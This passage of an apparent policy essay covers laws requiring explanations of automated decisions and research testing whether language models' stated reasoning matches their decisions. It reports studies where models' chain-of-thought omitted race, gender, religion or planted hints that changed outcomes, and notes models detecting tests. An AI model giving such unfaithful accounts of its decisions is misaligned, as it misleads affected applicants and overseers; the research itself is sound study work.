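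Where California's rules apply, they require more than Colorado's statute. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on them. Afterwards, anyone who asks can learn how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. However, a rejected job applicant has to know to ask for this explanation, whereas Colorado requires notice without a request.

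### What a mass duty has produced

The EU's Digital Services Act offers the best evidence of what happens when companies must explain very large numbers of decisions. Article 17 requires platforms to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" whenever they remove a post or restrict an account. The statement must set out the facts, the rule applied, why the content broke it, and whether software made the decision. All but the smallest platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission.

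Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from September 2023. The platforms submitted 353 million, or about 41 every second, which is too many for people to write individually. In a separate study of 156 million statements over two months, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs found that software had detected and decided most of the cases.

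The platforms' statements differed more than their users' behaviour could plausibly explain. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X claimed to have used no automation. Some of the gap may reflect stricter moderation at TikTok, and some may come from platforms counting different things as a decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them involving X. Outsiders could make this comparison only because the platforms had reported the same moderation work in both places.

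Individual statements often explain little. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 of them, one from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for this. Of those 18, 15 restated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule. Another six gave only a brief reason, such as "Photo Quality Issue" for a rejected photograph, which Brandes did not count as an explanation under a stricter reading. In the remaining statement, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it didn't use, and named both.

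A language model did the first coding and Brandes then checked it, and 25 statements are far too few to estimate how common boilerplate is across the database. The statements that users receive may also contain more than those in the database, since they must at least explain how to appeal. But the earlier model of the official's choice predicts this pattern. Once software fills in a template, adding another reason that looks defensible takes almost no effort, and at 41 statements a second, there is little chance that anyone will question a particular one.

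The database also cannot show whether the duty to give reasons changed what platforms remove, because it contains no decisions from before the duty began. A refused mortgage usually matters more than a deleted photograph, so a lender has more reason than a platform to take care over each notice. But lenders and employers that automate their decisions can automate the explanations just as easily.

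### How the laws compare

Colorado's maximum penalty in the table comes from the National Law Review. The Colorado row is based on the assumption that the final rules keep the August draft's requirement to give principal reasons.

| Law | When the explanation is due | What it must contain | Who can examine it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Within 30 days of a complete application, or later on request | Principal reasons | Regulators, and courts if the applicant sues | Losses plus $10,000 in an individual suit |
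| GDPR | On request, normally within a month | Procedure and principles actually applied | Data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, with no deadline | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | National authorities and courts | Set by national law |
| Colorado | Within 30 days of the decision | The tool's role and the principal reasons | The attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
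| California | On request, normally within 45 days | How the system used the person's data, and its output | The state privacy agency and the attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Digital Services Act | When the restriction takes effect | Facts, rule and why the rule applies | The platform's complaints system, dispute bodies, regulators and courts | 6% of worldwide turnover |

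An automatic notice reaches people who would not have thought to ask, but having to write one for everybody encourages companies to use stock text. A right to ask produces fewer explanations, so in principle a company can take more trouble over each, and the person who asked is more likely to read it closely. The GDPR requires the most detail, because under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a company must explain the procedure it actually applied to the person's data. US credit law also requires accuracy, but a two-word answer can satisfy it.

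The size of the fines is a poor guide to how much they deter. A Colorado employer that sent 1,000 vague notices could in theory face $20 million in penalties. But if the attorney general thinks the fault can be fixed, the employer first gets 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Until that provision expires in 2030, an employer that gives a bad explanation for the first time may usually just have to write a better one, much like an agency after a remand. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's extra work, enough for two-fifths of one employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

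An individual complaint is also a weak way to detect a false explanation. Ortiz might learn that her score was 40 and that the software considered her employment history, but no law in the table entitles her to the scores of applicants with similar histories who got interviews. Workers who sue for discrimination can demand that kind of comparison and often use it to expose a pretext. A regulator could also rerun her application with one detail changed. These laws allow some regulators to investigate, but none requires them to run that test.

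## Tests of whether AI explanations match AI decisions

If a regulator reran Ana Ortiz's job application with one detail changed, it could learn whether that detail affected the outcome and then check whether the explanation she was given mentioned it. Researchers now run this comparison on AI models thousands of times in a single study. The results depend partly on which kind of explanation they check, because AI systems produce explanations in several different ways.

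### How AI systems produce explanations

Many lenders use statistical models that output only a number. To explain a refusal, a lender can apply a separate method that scores how much each input contributed to the result. The method might replace the applicant's income with a typical value and record how much the output changes. These scores depend on what the method treats as typical. In the earlier credit example, the main reason changed from length of employment to debt when the lender compared the applicant with a different group. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, notes that different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model.

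When an AI explanation scores how much each input mattered, researchers can test the scores by deleting the highest-scoring inputs. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) did this with a system that predicts whether software tests will fail. Deleting the three program statements with the highest scores changed 52 percent of the predictions, while deleting three random statements changed 6 percent. The scores clearly identified statements that mattered, although almost half of the predictions stayed the same without them.

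Computer scientists have shown that a company can also make a biased model look fair by trying many simple approximations of it and publishing, as its explanation, one that reproduces most of the model's decisions without using race. If the approximation matches 95 of every 100 decisions, the other five may be the ones in which race mattered.

If someone asks a language model why it rejected an applicant, it generates a new text from the application, its earlier answer and the question, not from a record of how it reached that answer. The explanation may be accurate, since the same model is processing the same application, but it may also be merely plausible, like the reasons shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings.

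Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then generates its answer from both the application and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the decision, while an explanation written afterward cannot. But the application also affects the answer directly, so an applicant's name might influence the answer without affecting the reasoning at all. Or the name might lead the model to write more about the applicant's debts and then reject the application because of what it wrote. In that case, the debts and the name were both operative reasons, but the reasoning leaves out the name.

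Some written reasoning seems to have little effect on a model's answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 short texts were positive or negative, and found that a step in its reasoning was necessary to the answer 14.1 percent of the time. When prompted to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but the figure rose only to 15.4 percent. The task was easy enough to do without reasoning, so steps may matter more in harder tasks.

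*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in each pair was usually very similar until the end. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer.

### The paired test and its two measures

A paired test of explanations changes one factor, *X*, and produces two measures:

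share of outcomes that change = cases whose outcome changes ÷ all cases

share of changes that the explanation discloses = changed cases whose explanation mentions *X* ÷ cases whose outcome changes

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications through an employer's hiring software twice, once with a Latino name and once with a white-sounding name. The outcome changes for 60 applications (6 percent), and ethnicity appears in the explanation for 3 of those 60 (5 percent).

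| | Interviewed with the white name | Rejected with the white name |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed with the Latino name | 185 | 15 |
| Rejected with the Latino name | 45 | 755 |

The software selects 230 applicants for interviews under white names and 200 under Latino names, a gap of 3 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the interview rates would find a net difference of 30 people and could miss that the name had decided 60 cases, 15 of them in favour of the Latino applicant.

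Given the 5 percent figure, a court hearing a discrimination case could learn little from an explanation that doesn't mention ethnicity. In 57 of the 60 changed cases, the applicant would read only about lawful reasons, such as limited experience. A court that accepted those reasons would miss 95 percent of the cases in which the name made the difference. That percentage applies only to the changed cases. The name made no difference to the other 940 applications, so leaving it out of their explanations was correct. Before reading an explanation, the court would put the chance that the name mattered at 6 percent. If none of the other 940 explanations mentioned ethnicity, reading one that didn't mention it would lower the chance only to 5.7 percent (57 of 997).

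The figure would not prove that anyone lied, since a manager who passed on the software's explanation might believe it. The 60 changed outcomes are the evidence that ethnicity affected the decisions.

Some of those 60 changes could also be accidental. Language models often include a random element, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. If 20 of the 1,000 outcomes changed when the auditor reran the applications unaltered, the name probably caused only about 40 of the 60 changes. To examine Ortiz's case, the auditor could run her application 100 times under each name. If the software rejected it 80 times under her own name and 50 times under the other, ethnicity clearly affected her chances, although nobody could tell whether it determined the original decision.

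### From planted hints to hiring decisions

The early tests on language models used planted hints. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with added cues towards a particular answer, and found that the models' written reasoning could leave out a cue that had steered them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, and found that these models also often failed to mention hints they had used. Planting a hint lets the experimenter know exactly what changed, but a hint about the answer to an exam question has little in common with the factors in a loan application.

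Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions by giving models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and telling them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in simple versions of the task. When the prompt also described the employer, using text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over White ones. In other comparisons, the models favoured women over men.

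In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than the others. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge either factor for any of them. With only 63 résumés, the true rate of disclosure could be as high as about 5 percent. Spamann and Klöhn found a similar omission in the reasons federal judges gave.

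Karvonen and Marks also confirmed the cause without relying on explanations. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. In four open models, they found how those numbers differed on average between Black and White people, and between men and women, then adjusted each applicant's numbers to the midpoint. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender had affected the decisions. No one can run a similar test on a hiring manager.

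Auditors can't test for factors they don't think of, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read sample applications and suggest factors that might matter. Their software then created two versions of each application for each suggested factor. It reported a hidden bias if the factor shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Besides race and gender biases, they found hidden preferences for formal writing and good English in some models' loan decisions.

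In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. People in the résumé experiments justified their choices in much the same way.

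The 3.7-point gap is the net result of changes in both directions. A rough calculation from the study's significance test suggests that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of those changes may have been random, in which case religion had no influence for the reasoning to disclose. The 12.4 percent figure may therefore make the model's reasoning look somewhat less transparent than it was.

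Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as mentioned even if the reasoning dismissed it, which can also make models look more candid than they are. For one race-related factor, race came up in 6 percent of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's. But Grok's reasoning about loans sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did change the decision, that statement would be false, which is worse than leaving the detail out, yet it would raise the model's disclosure score.

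All the hidden gender biases in the study favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that features of the test applications may have influenced the direction of these biases. If the direction is right, white and male applicants would be among the likely claimants against an employer using such a model. Since *Ames*, they need no more evidence than other claimants.

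### Influences that arrive in a file

Tests in 2026 covered newer models and more ways of influencing them. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of cases, ranging from 2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 57 percent for Qwen3-235B, though the latter figure comes from few trials. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99.4 percent of the time.

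The evidence is weak for Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The 20.7 percent figure covers every case, including many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so there was no influence to report. The 99.4 percent figure comes from a leading question. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they still reported one 68.2 percent of the time. A regulation that rewarded companies for mentioning sensitive factors might similarly produce many false reports of such factors.

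In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about the user's political views or other preferences. They used a stricter standard, counting a disclosure only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user, since reasoning can mention a preference without stating that it affected the answer. To exclude the models' existing leanings, they used only questions on which a model gave no firm answer without the cue.

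All 15 models disclosed the tailoring less often when the preference was in a document fetched by a software tool than when identical text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Hiring and lending software often works from files it retrieves, such as credit reports, so tests that put the cue in the question may overstate how much the software's reasoning would reveal.

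Gema and colleagues combine the two measures into one, the share of all cases in which the model follows the cue without disclosing it. In the invented hiring example, this share would be 6 percent × (1 − 5 percent) = 5.7 percent, or 57 applicants in every 1,000. A company could lower it by making its software either disclose more or be less biased, but only reducing the bias would help applicants get a fair decision.

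Newer models do not necessarily reveal more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, because any short explanation leaves things out, and US credit law requires only the principal reasons for a refusal. The argument is strongest when the omitted factor made little difference, and much weaker when a paired test shows that changing the factor reversed the outcome, especially if the law forbids using that factor.

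Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model could answer "Yes" when asked whether X was greater than Y and also when asked whether Y was greater than X. The two answers cannot both be right, so the model must have written a justification for at least one false answer.

### Testing the reasons that a model does give

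An explanation can also name a factor that made no difference. A tester can check for this by changing that factor and seeing whether the decision changes. If a lender's denial notice cites a short employment history, the tester reruns the application with a longer one.

Rastogi tried this on small open models that chose between short profiles, mostly of films and people. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about a director's death and asked again, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not cause the switch.

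In one group of three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the model's decision outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence did by 3.6 to 1. Rastogi found no clear effect of this kind with three other models, or when the first three chose between six profiles instead of four. About 32 percent of the models' specific objections were about supposedly missing facts that were in the profile. An applicant could spot that kind of error without an experiment, by comparing the explanation with the application.

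Larger models may be better at identifying what would change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Success rates rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This skill is narrower than disclosing everything that affects an answer, because changing an applicant's income may reverse a refusal even if changing the applicant's name would have reversed it too.

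An accurate explanation of what would change a decision can still mislead an applicant later. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who acts on a bank's explanation and is two years older by the time she meets its condition. If the bank's model treats age in a complicated way, an improvement that would have been enough when the bank refused her may no longer be.

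A company can run such checks before it sends an explanation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for assessing possible money laundering that tested its explanations by changing the evidence. The check raised a faithfulness score to 0.76, from 0.57 for a version that retrieved documents but did not run the check.

### Whether requiring reasons changes a model's decision

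Experiments on judges suggested that writing reasons before a decision can change it. Katz and Zamir looked for this effect in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They again set legal rules against fairness, and compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, unlike those of humans.

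One likely explanation is that the models already applied one standard almost exclusively, so having to give reasons could change little. When the prompt told them to follow the law, they largely ignored fairness, and when it told them to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Human decision-makers tried to balance the two, so having to write reasons could move them towards the legal rule. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found a similar rigidity when they gave GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, whereas Spamann and Klöhn had found the reverse with judges.

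Requiring an explanation can change a model's decisions in other tasks. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models made more rational choices about risk when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. However, more than half of the models trained to reason made stable choices whatever explanation the prompt requested. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, asking for brief reasoning removed the racial gap that the Meta description had created, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer that relied on written reasoning to prevent bias could lose that protection by becoming more selective.

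Supplying legal material may affect a model's decisions more than asking it for reasons. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked seven models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide cases about freedom of assembly. Giving the models relevant passages or a structured map of the court's doctrine brought both their outcomes and their reasons closer to the court's. Katz and Zamir found that precedents made little difference, but their cases pitted a formal rule against fairness. The human rights cases required a more open-ended weighing of interests, which may leave more room for guidance. Engel and colleagues used only 13 test cases, and a model that gives reasons resembling a court's may not have decided for those reasons.

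The threat of review did the most to improve people's behaviour in Stiglitz's experiments, but it seems to have less effect on models. When Mehta told models that their reasoning was being monitored, the share that mentioned the hint rose only from 20.7 to 21.8 percent. Gema and colleagues got inconsistent results from a similar warning. But a warning in a prompt is a poor substitute for real review, because the model loses nothing by ignoring it, while the company that uses the model can lose money or a court case.

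### What makes software easier and harder to test than people

A researcher can give a model the same file with and without one fact and compare its decisions, because the model can be run with no memory of the first attempt. A human examiner would remember the file, so a study of people would compare two groups instead. Testing a model is also much cheaper, which let Katz and Zamir collect so many decisions.

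Researchers can also deliberately give a model a bias and check whether their test finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without revealing this in its reasoning. Their method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. Psychologists have no comparable way to measure how many biased judges their experiments miss.

These advantages depend on access to the system that made the decision, and companies change their systems often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on that summer's updates, says that ChatGPT was switching to an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol while other OpenAI products still used the July version. An applicant who knew only the model's name would not know which version to test. By the time a dispute reaches court, the version that rejected the applicant may no longer be available.

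The employer's instructions to the model, which applicants don't normally see, can matter as much as the model's version. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding a company description or a rule about selectivity to the prompt can create a bias that simpler tests miss. An auditor who tested the model without the employer's prompt could approve a hiring tool that discriminates in use. Models may also detect that they are being tested. In one part of their study, Gema and colleagues excluded the 14 percent of Kimi K2.6's responses that showed signs of this.

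Often a person makes the final decision. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an American Arbitration Association service that, according to the association's chief technology officer, is meant "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. If the reviewer approves everything, a paired test of the software effectively tests the decision too. If the reviewer sometimes disagrees, the software and the reviewer may have different operative reasons, and the stated reason could come from either.

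Rerunning the software would show whether Ortiz's name lowered her score to 40, but not whether the hiring manager would have rejected her with a score of 60. To estimate that, a researcher would have to show her application with different scores to many similar managers, who would again be volunteers making hypothetical decisions.

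## How to write a reason requirement for AI decisions

To make reasons constrain AI decisions, a legislature would have to demand more than the present laws do, starting with paired tests, which none of them requires. It would also have to decide what should count as a reason, which researchers disagree about.

### Explanation, justification or testing

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it, whether or not they led to the decision. Wasserstrom drew much the same distinction for judges.

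One argument for explanations is that they can reveal a bad rule. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, but only because they went to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. Doctors who could read the rule knew at once that it was wrong.

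Selbst and Barocas think this works only when a rule is obviously good or bad. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, the doctors could not have said whether the link was a mistake or a discovery. An explanation shows what the rules are but not why they were chosen. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices, such as whether a lender built its model to minimise defaults or to maximise profit. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) are harsher. They use the term "fool's gold" for explanations that a second method produces for a model nobody can read. They prefer models simple enough to read directly, where those are suitable, and accept that such models may be less accurate.

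Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people refused credit need a justification, while technical explanations suit the engineers who build the models. Lawyers shown passages that software had highlighted as important were unsure what to make of them. A bank that sends customers such material complies with the law on paper but leaves them no better off, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction". Judges aren't expected to explain their rulings by describing their brain activity. Górski would have the bank set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. A bank that buys a credit score can't justify a refusal by citing the score alone, just as a judge who hears an expert witness can't justify a ruling by saying that the expert decided.

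Górski wants this to supplement technical information, not replace all of it, and concedes that language models can already write "seemingly convincing" justifications. That matters because a lender may usually grant or refuse a loan as it sees fit, so Ana Ortiz's debts might justify a refusal even if her ethnicity tipped the decision. A justification works best where a rule leaves the lender no choice, since it then shows whether the lender followed the rule.

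In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes relying mainly on testing, because asking agencies to explain an AI system's output in conventional reasons shows only that they "can tell a good story" about it. Courts would defer to an agency if independent auditors had checked its system and the agency kept a dossier on the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. A challenger could still win by finding a flaw that the audit missed.

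Caputo also argues that AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise than human officials do. In an agency with several thousand examiners, overturning one biased examiner's decision does little for other claimants, but correcting a shared model changes every later decision. Researchers may eventually be able to inspect a model's reasoning in a way they can't inspect an examiner's. Software could also cheaply write each claimant an individual letter instead of boilerplate.

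Caputo concedes that an agency might use such letters to give justifications "designed to discourage appeals", and replies that human officials can do the same. They can, but software makes it easier to do well, because an agency could try ten versions of a refusal letter on thousands of claimants and keep the one that produced the fewest appeals. A mistake in a shared model also spreads as efficiently as a correction. The proposal is untested, and Caputo says it would be proved wrong if the cost of audits rose in step with the complexity of the systems, since the dossier would then only add paperwork.

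Individual reasons can expose errors that testing a whole system misses. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can still refuse Ortiz a loan because her file contains a stranger's debts, and she is the person most likely to notice the mistake. She can't see how the lender treats everybody else, but an auditor can. A good requirement would therefore give her reasons and give an auditor the means to test them.

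### Criteria and records

In some of the experiments on biased choices, people judged more fairly when they committed to their criteria before seeing the cases. A rule could require a lender to file its factors, its pass mark and the outcome it is trying to predict before it scores anyone.

This finding only partly applies to machines. A conventional scoring model uses one formula for everybody, so its standards can't vary to suit a favoured applicant, though the lender can change the model. Language models need closer monitoring because their standards can vary between applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues found.

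Committing to criteria early can also lock in bad ones. Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system, described by Winnie Taylor in 1980, that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months. People who had stayed longer got fewer points until they reached seven and a half years. A lender should have to state its criteria and explain why it chose each one. It also needs a way to update its model. Caputo suggests a rule, also untried, that agencies give notice whenever an update materially changes the results, the factors behind them or the groups affected. Agencies could still make small repairs without notice.

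The second choice is whether to require a record at the time of the decision and ban later justifications. American agencies have been subject to a version of this rule since *Chenery*. For AI, the ban should cover any explanation that the system generates after a complaint. The record would contain the application, the model's version and instructions, its output and the reasons sent to the applicant. As Brandes points out, a person cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded.

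Writing reasons early may improve people's decisions, but Katz and Zamir saw little effect on language models. For machines, the main value of a record is therefore that somebody can use it to rerun the decision. The drawback is that lenders must store sensitive files for years and keep old models working. Lenders should also be free to correct a mistaken letter, but not to defend the original refusal with the new reason.

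*Pramana* (2026) proposes a record in which each reason for refusing credit comes with a check that the customer or an examiner can rerun against the underlying data. The check would catch a lender that wrongly said the customer had missed three payments, but not one that cited three real missed payments that had made no difference to its decision. The proposal is untested.

### Reasons specific enough to contest

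A refused applicant may want to know how to get approved in the future or whether the lender was wrong to refuse her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that the usual explanation methods mostly help with the first question. Suppose an explanation shows that Ortiz would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like her, but it doesn't show that the model made one in her case.

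Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the lender grounds to reverse its decision by its own standards. The data about Ortiz may be wrong. The lender may have overlooked a fact that outweighs the rest. Other models that are just as accurate and well founded may also give different results for her, which would mean her refusal depended on which model the lender happened to pick. They argue that EU data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that it can help someone to know how uncertain the model's prediction was in their case, although that isn't really an explanation.

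A notice that people can contest would therefore include the values the lender used, such as "two years in your current job", as well as the factor's name. It should also include how close the applicant came to approval. Selbst and Barocas cite another of Taylor's examples, an imagined score built from eight factors. The lender could truthfully tell someone who falls one point short that any of the eight was a principal reason, since a small improvement in any of them would have been enough. According to the official commentary on US credit law, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the lender would have to pick four arbitrarily. Applicants would learn more from being told that they missed by one point than from all four reasons.

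Lenders object that such detail gives away trade secrets and helps people game the score. Comparing several models would also cost money, and a lender that approved everyone its models disagreed about would probably have more defaults. US lenders have named specific factors for half a century, but a right to learn that other models disagreed is untested.

A requirement can also make the reasons public, which was part of the reform that made uncompeted federal contracts rarer. But publishing loan refusals would expose people's finances, and the EU's database of content moderation decisions shows that companies readily fill a public register with template text. Publishing the rules behind decisions makes more sense. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes public rulebooks with a log of changes, plain letters for decisions with serious consequences, and an impartial review.

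Abiri wants the public to accept AI decisions as rightful, and the research behind the proposal finds that people accept bad news more readily when they can understand the explanation. If so, a clear but false decision letter would also persuade people to give up challenging a decision. It is therefore more important for someone other than the recipient to check a letter when it is easy to accept.

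### Reviewers, auditors and remedies

Review accounted for most of the effect in Stiglitz's experiments. Deeks (2019) expects the threat of review to influence agencies that use AI, because if judges demand explainable AI, agency heads will insist on it before anyone sues. For review to have this influence, the reviewer needs the full record and the power to overturn the decision. Review also causes delay, as it has for American veterans.

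An auditor can go further and run paired tests on stored applications, though this has not been tried as a routine legal duty. The law would also have to specify which test to use, because accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has either high debts or a short time in their job. Ortiz has both, but her refusal letter mentions only the debts. One way to test the letter is to keep her debts, replace everything else with typical values, and see whether the model still refuses her. It does, so the letter passes. Another is to replace her debts and keep everything else. The model still refuses her because of her short time in the job, so the letter fails. A lender allowed to choose the test would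 choose the first one, which its letter passes.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. They examined one US bank's proposed method of selecting reasons and found that the purpose of credit notices supported some of its features but didn't settle others. If a notice is supposed to tell people what kept them from getting a loan, the second test is better, because Ortiz could pay off her debts and still be refused.

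The last choice is the remedy. Few of the veterans' claims that came back from court succeeded on the same evidence, and a lender that only has to send a better letter has even less reason to reconsider. Reopening the outcome is harder when one system has decided a million cases. Caputo would often leave the decisions in force while the agency repairs the system, because cancelling them all could leave people without a settled decision even though the fault never affected them. But Caputo accepts that a court may have to cancel the decisions if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

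Software makes it much easier to correct past decisions. An agency can't easily ask its examiners to decide 10,000 old claims again, but it can run the stored files through a corrected model and have a person review only those whose result changes. This would meet Abiri's demand that remedies repair both the outcome and the rule. The approach is untested, and it depends on the agency having kept the files.

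### One refused loan under two requirements

Suppose Ortiz applies for a loan. The pass mark is 60 and the lender's model gives her 54. Compared with a typical successful applicant, she loses 2 points for having only two years in her job and 9 points for her neighbourhood. The lender would rather not discuss neighbourhoods, so it tells her that it refused the loan because of her length of employment.

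The model scored Ortiz's employment, so the lender didn't invent that factor. But she would still have been refused with a typical employment record, scoring 56, whereas a typical neighbourhood would have brought her score to 63 and got her the loan. US credit law already forbids this letter because it leaves out the principal reason, but Ortiz has no way to find that out.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
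|---|---|---|
| What Ortiz receives | "Length of employment" | Her score, the pass mark, the points each reason cost her, the data used and how to get a review |
| What the lender keeps | A copy of the letter | The application, the model's version and settings, the score and the letter |
| What an auditor can check | Whether the letter arrived on time | Whether changing the stated reasons reverses the refusal |
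| What follows from a false reason | A new letter | A new decision for Ortiz and for others refused in the same way |

Under the weak requirement, Ortiz would discover the false reason only if she sued and obtained the lender's files. The strong requirement makes the lender test the letter before sending it, and this letter fails because the test gives a score of only 56. If the lender skips the test, Ortiz can still see that a 2-point deduction doesn't explain a 6-point shortfall. The lender could also lie about the points and claim that her employment took off 7, but a reviewer or auditor who reran her application would detect the lie by getting 56 instead of 61. To defeat that check, the lender would have to tamper with the stored model, so it should have to deposit a copy with somebody else.

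Even if the letter honestly gave her neighbourhood as the reason, Ortiz couldn't tell whether it was standing in for her ethnicity. Ethnicity isn't an input to the model, so changing it on her file wouldn't change the decision. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender can truthfully cite a factor like neighbourhood while an applicant who sees only her own result can't tell whom else it affects. An auditor can find out by removing neighbourhood from the model. Suppose that doing so cuts refusals of Latino applicants from 45 to 36 percent, and refusals of everyone else from 30 to 29 percent. The lender then needs the kind of justification Górski wants, showing why neighbourhood is relevant to repaying a loan and why no fairer factor would do.

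Lenders, regulators and researchers have used several parts of the strong requirement separately. The combination is untested and would be expensive for a small lender.

### When a person adopts the AI's recommendation

Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 54 and a recommendation to refuse, agrees, and gives Ortiz's short employment history as the reason in the letter. The officer may sincerely believe this. But if the officer would have approved the loan without the recommendation, the recommendation was an operative reason that the letter omits.

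The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends which immigration action officials should consider next. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the ICO that human review of these recommendations was inadequate.

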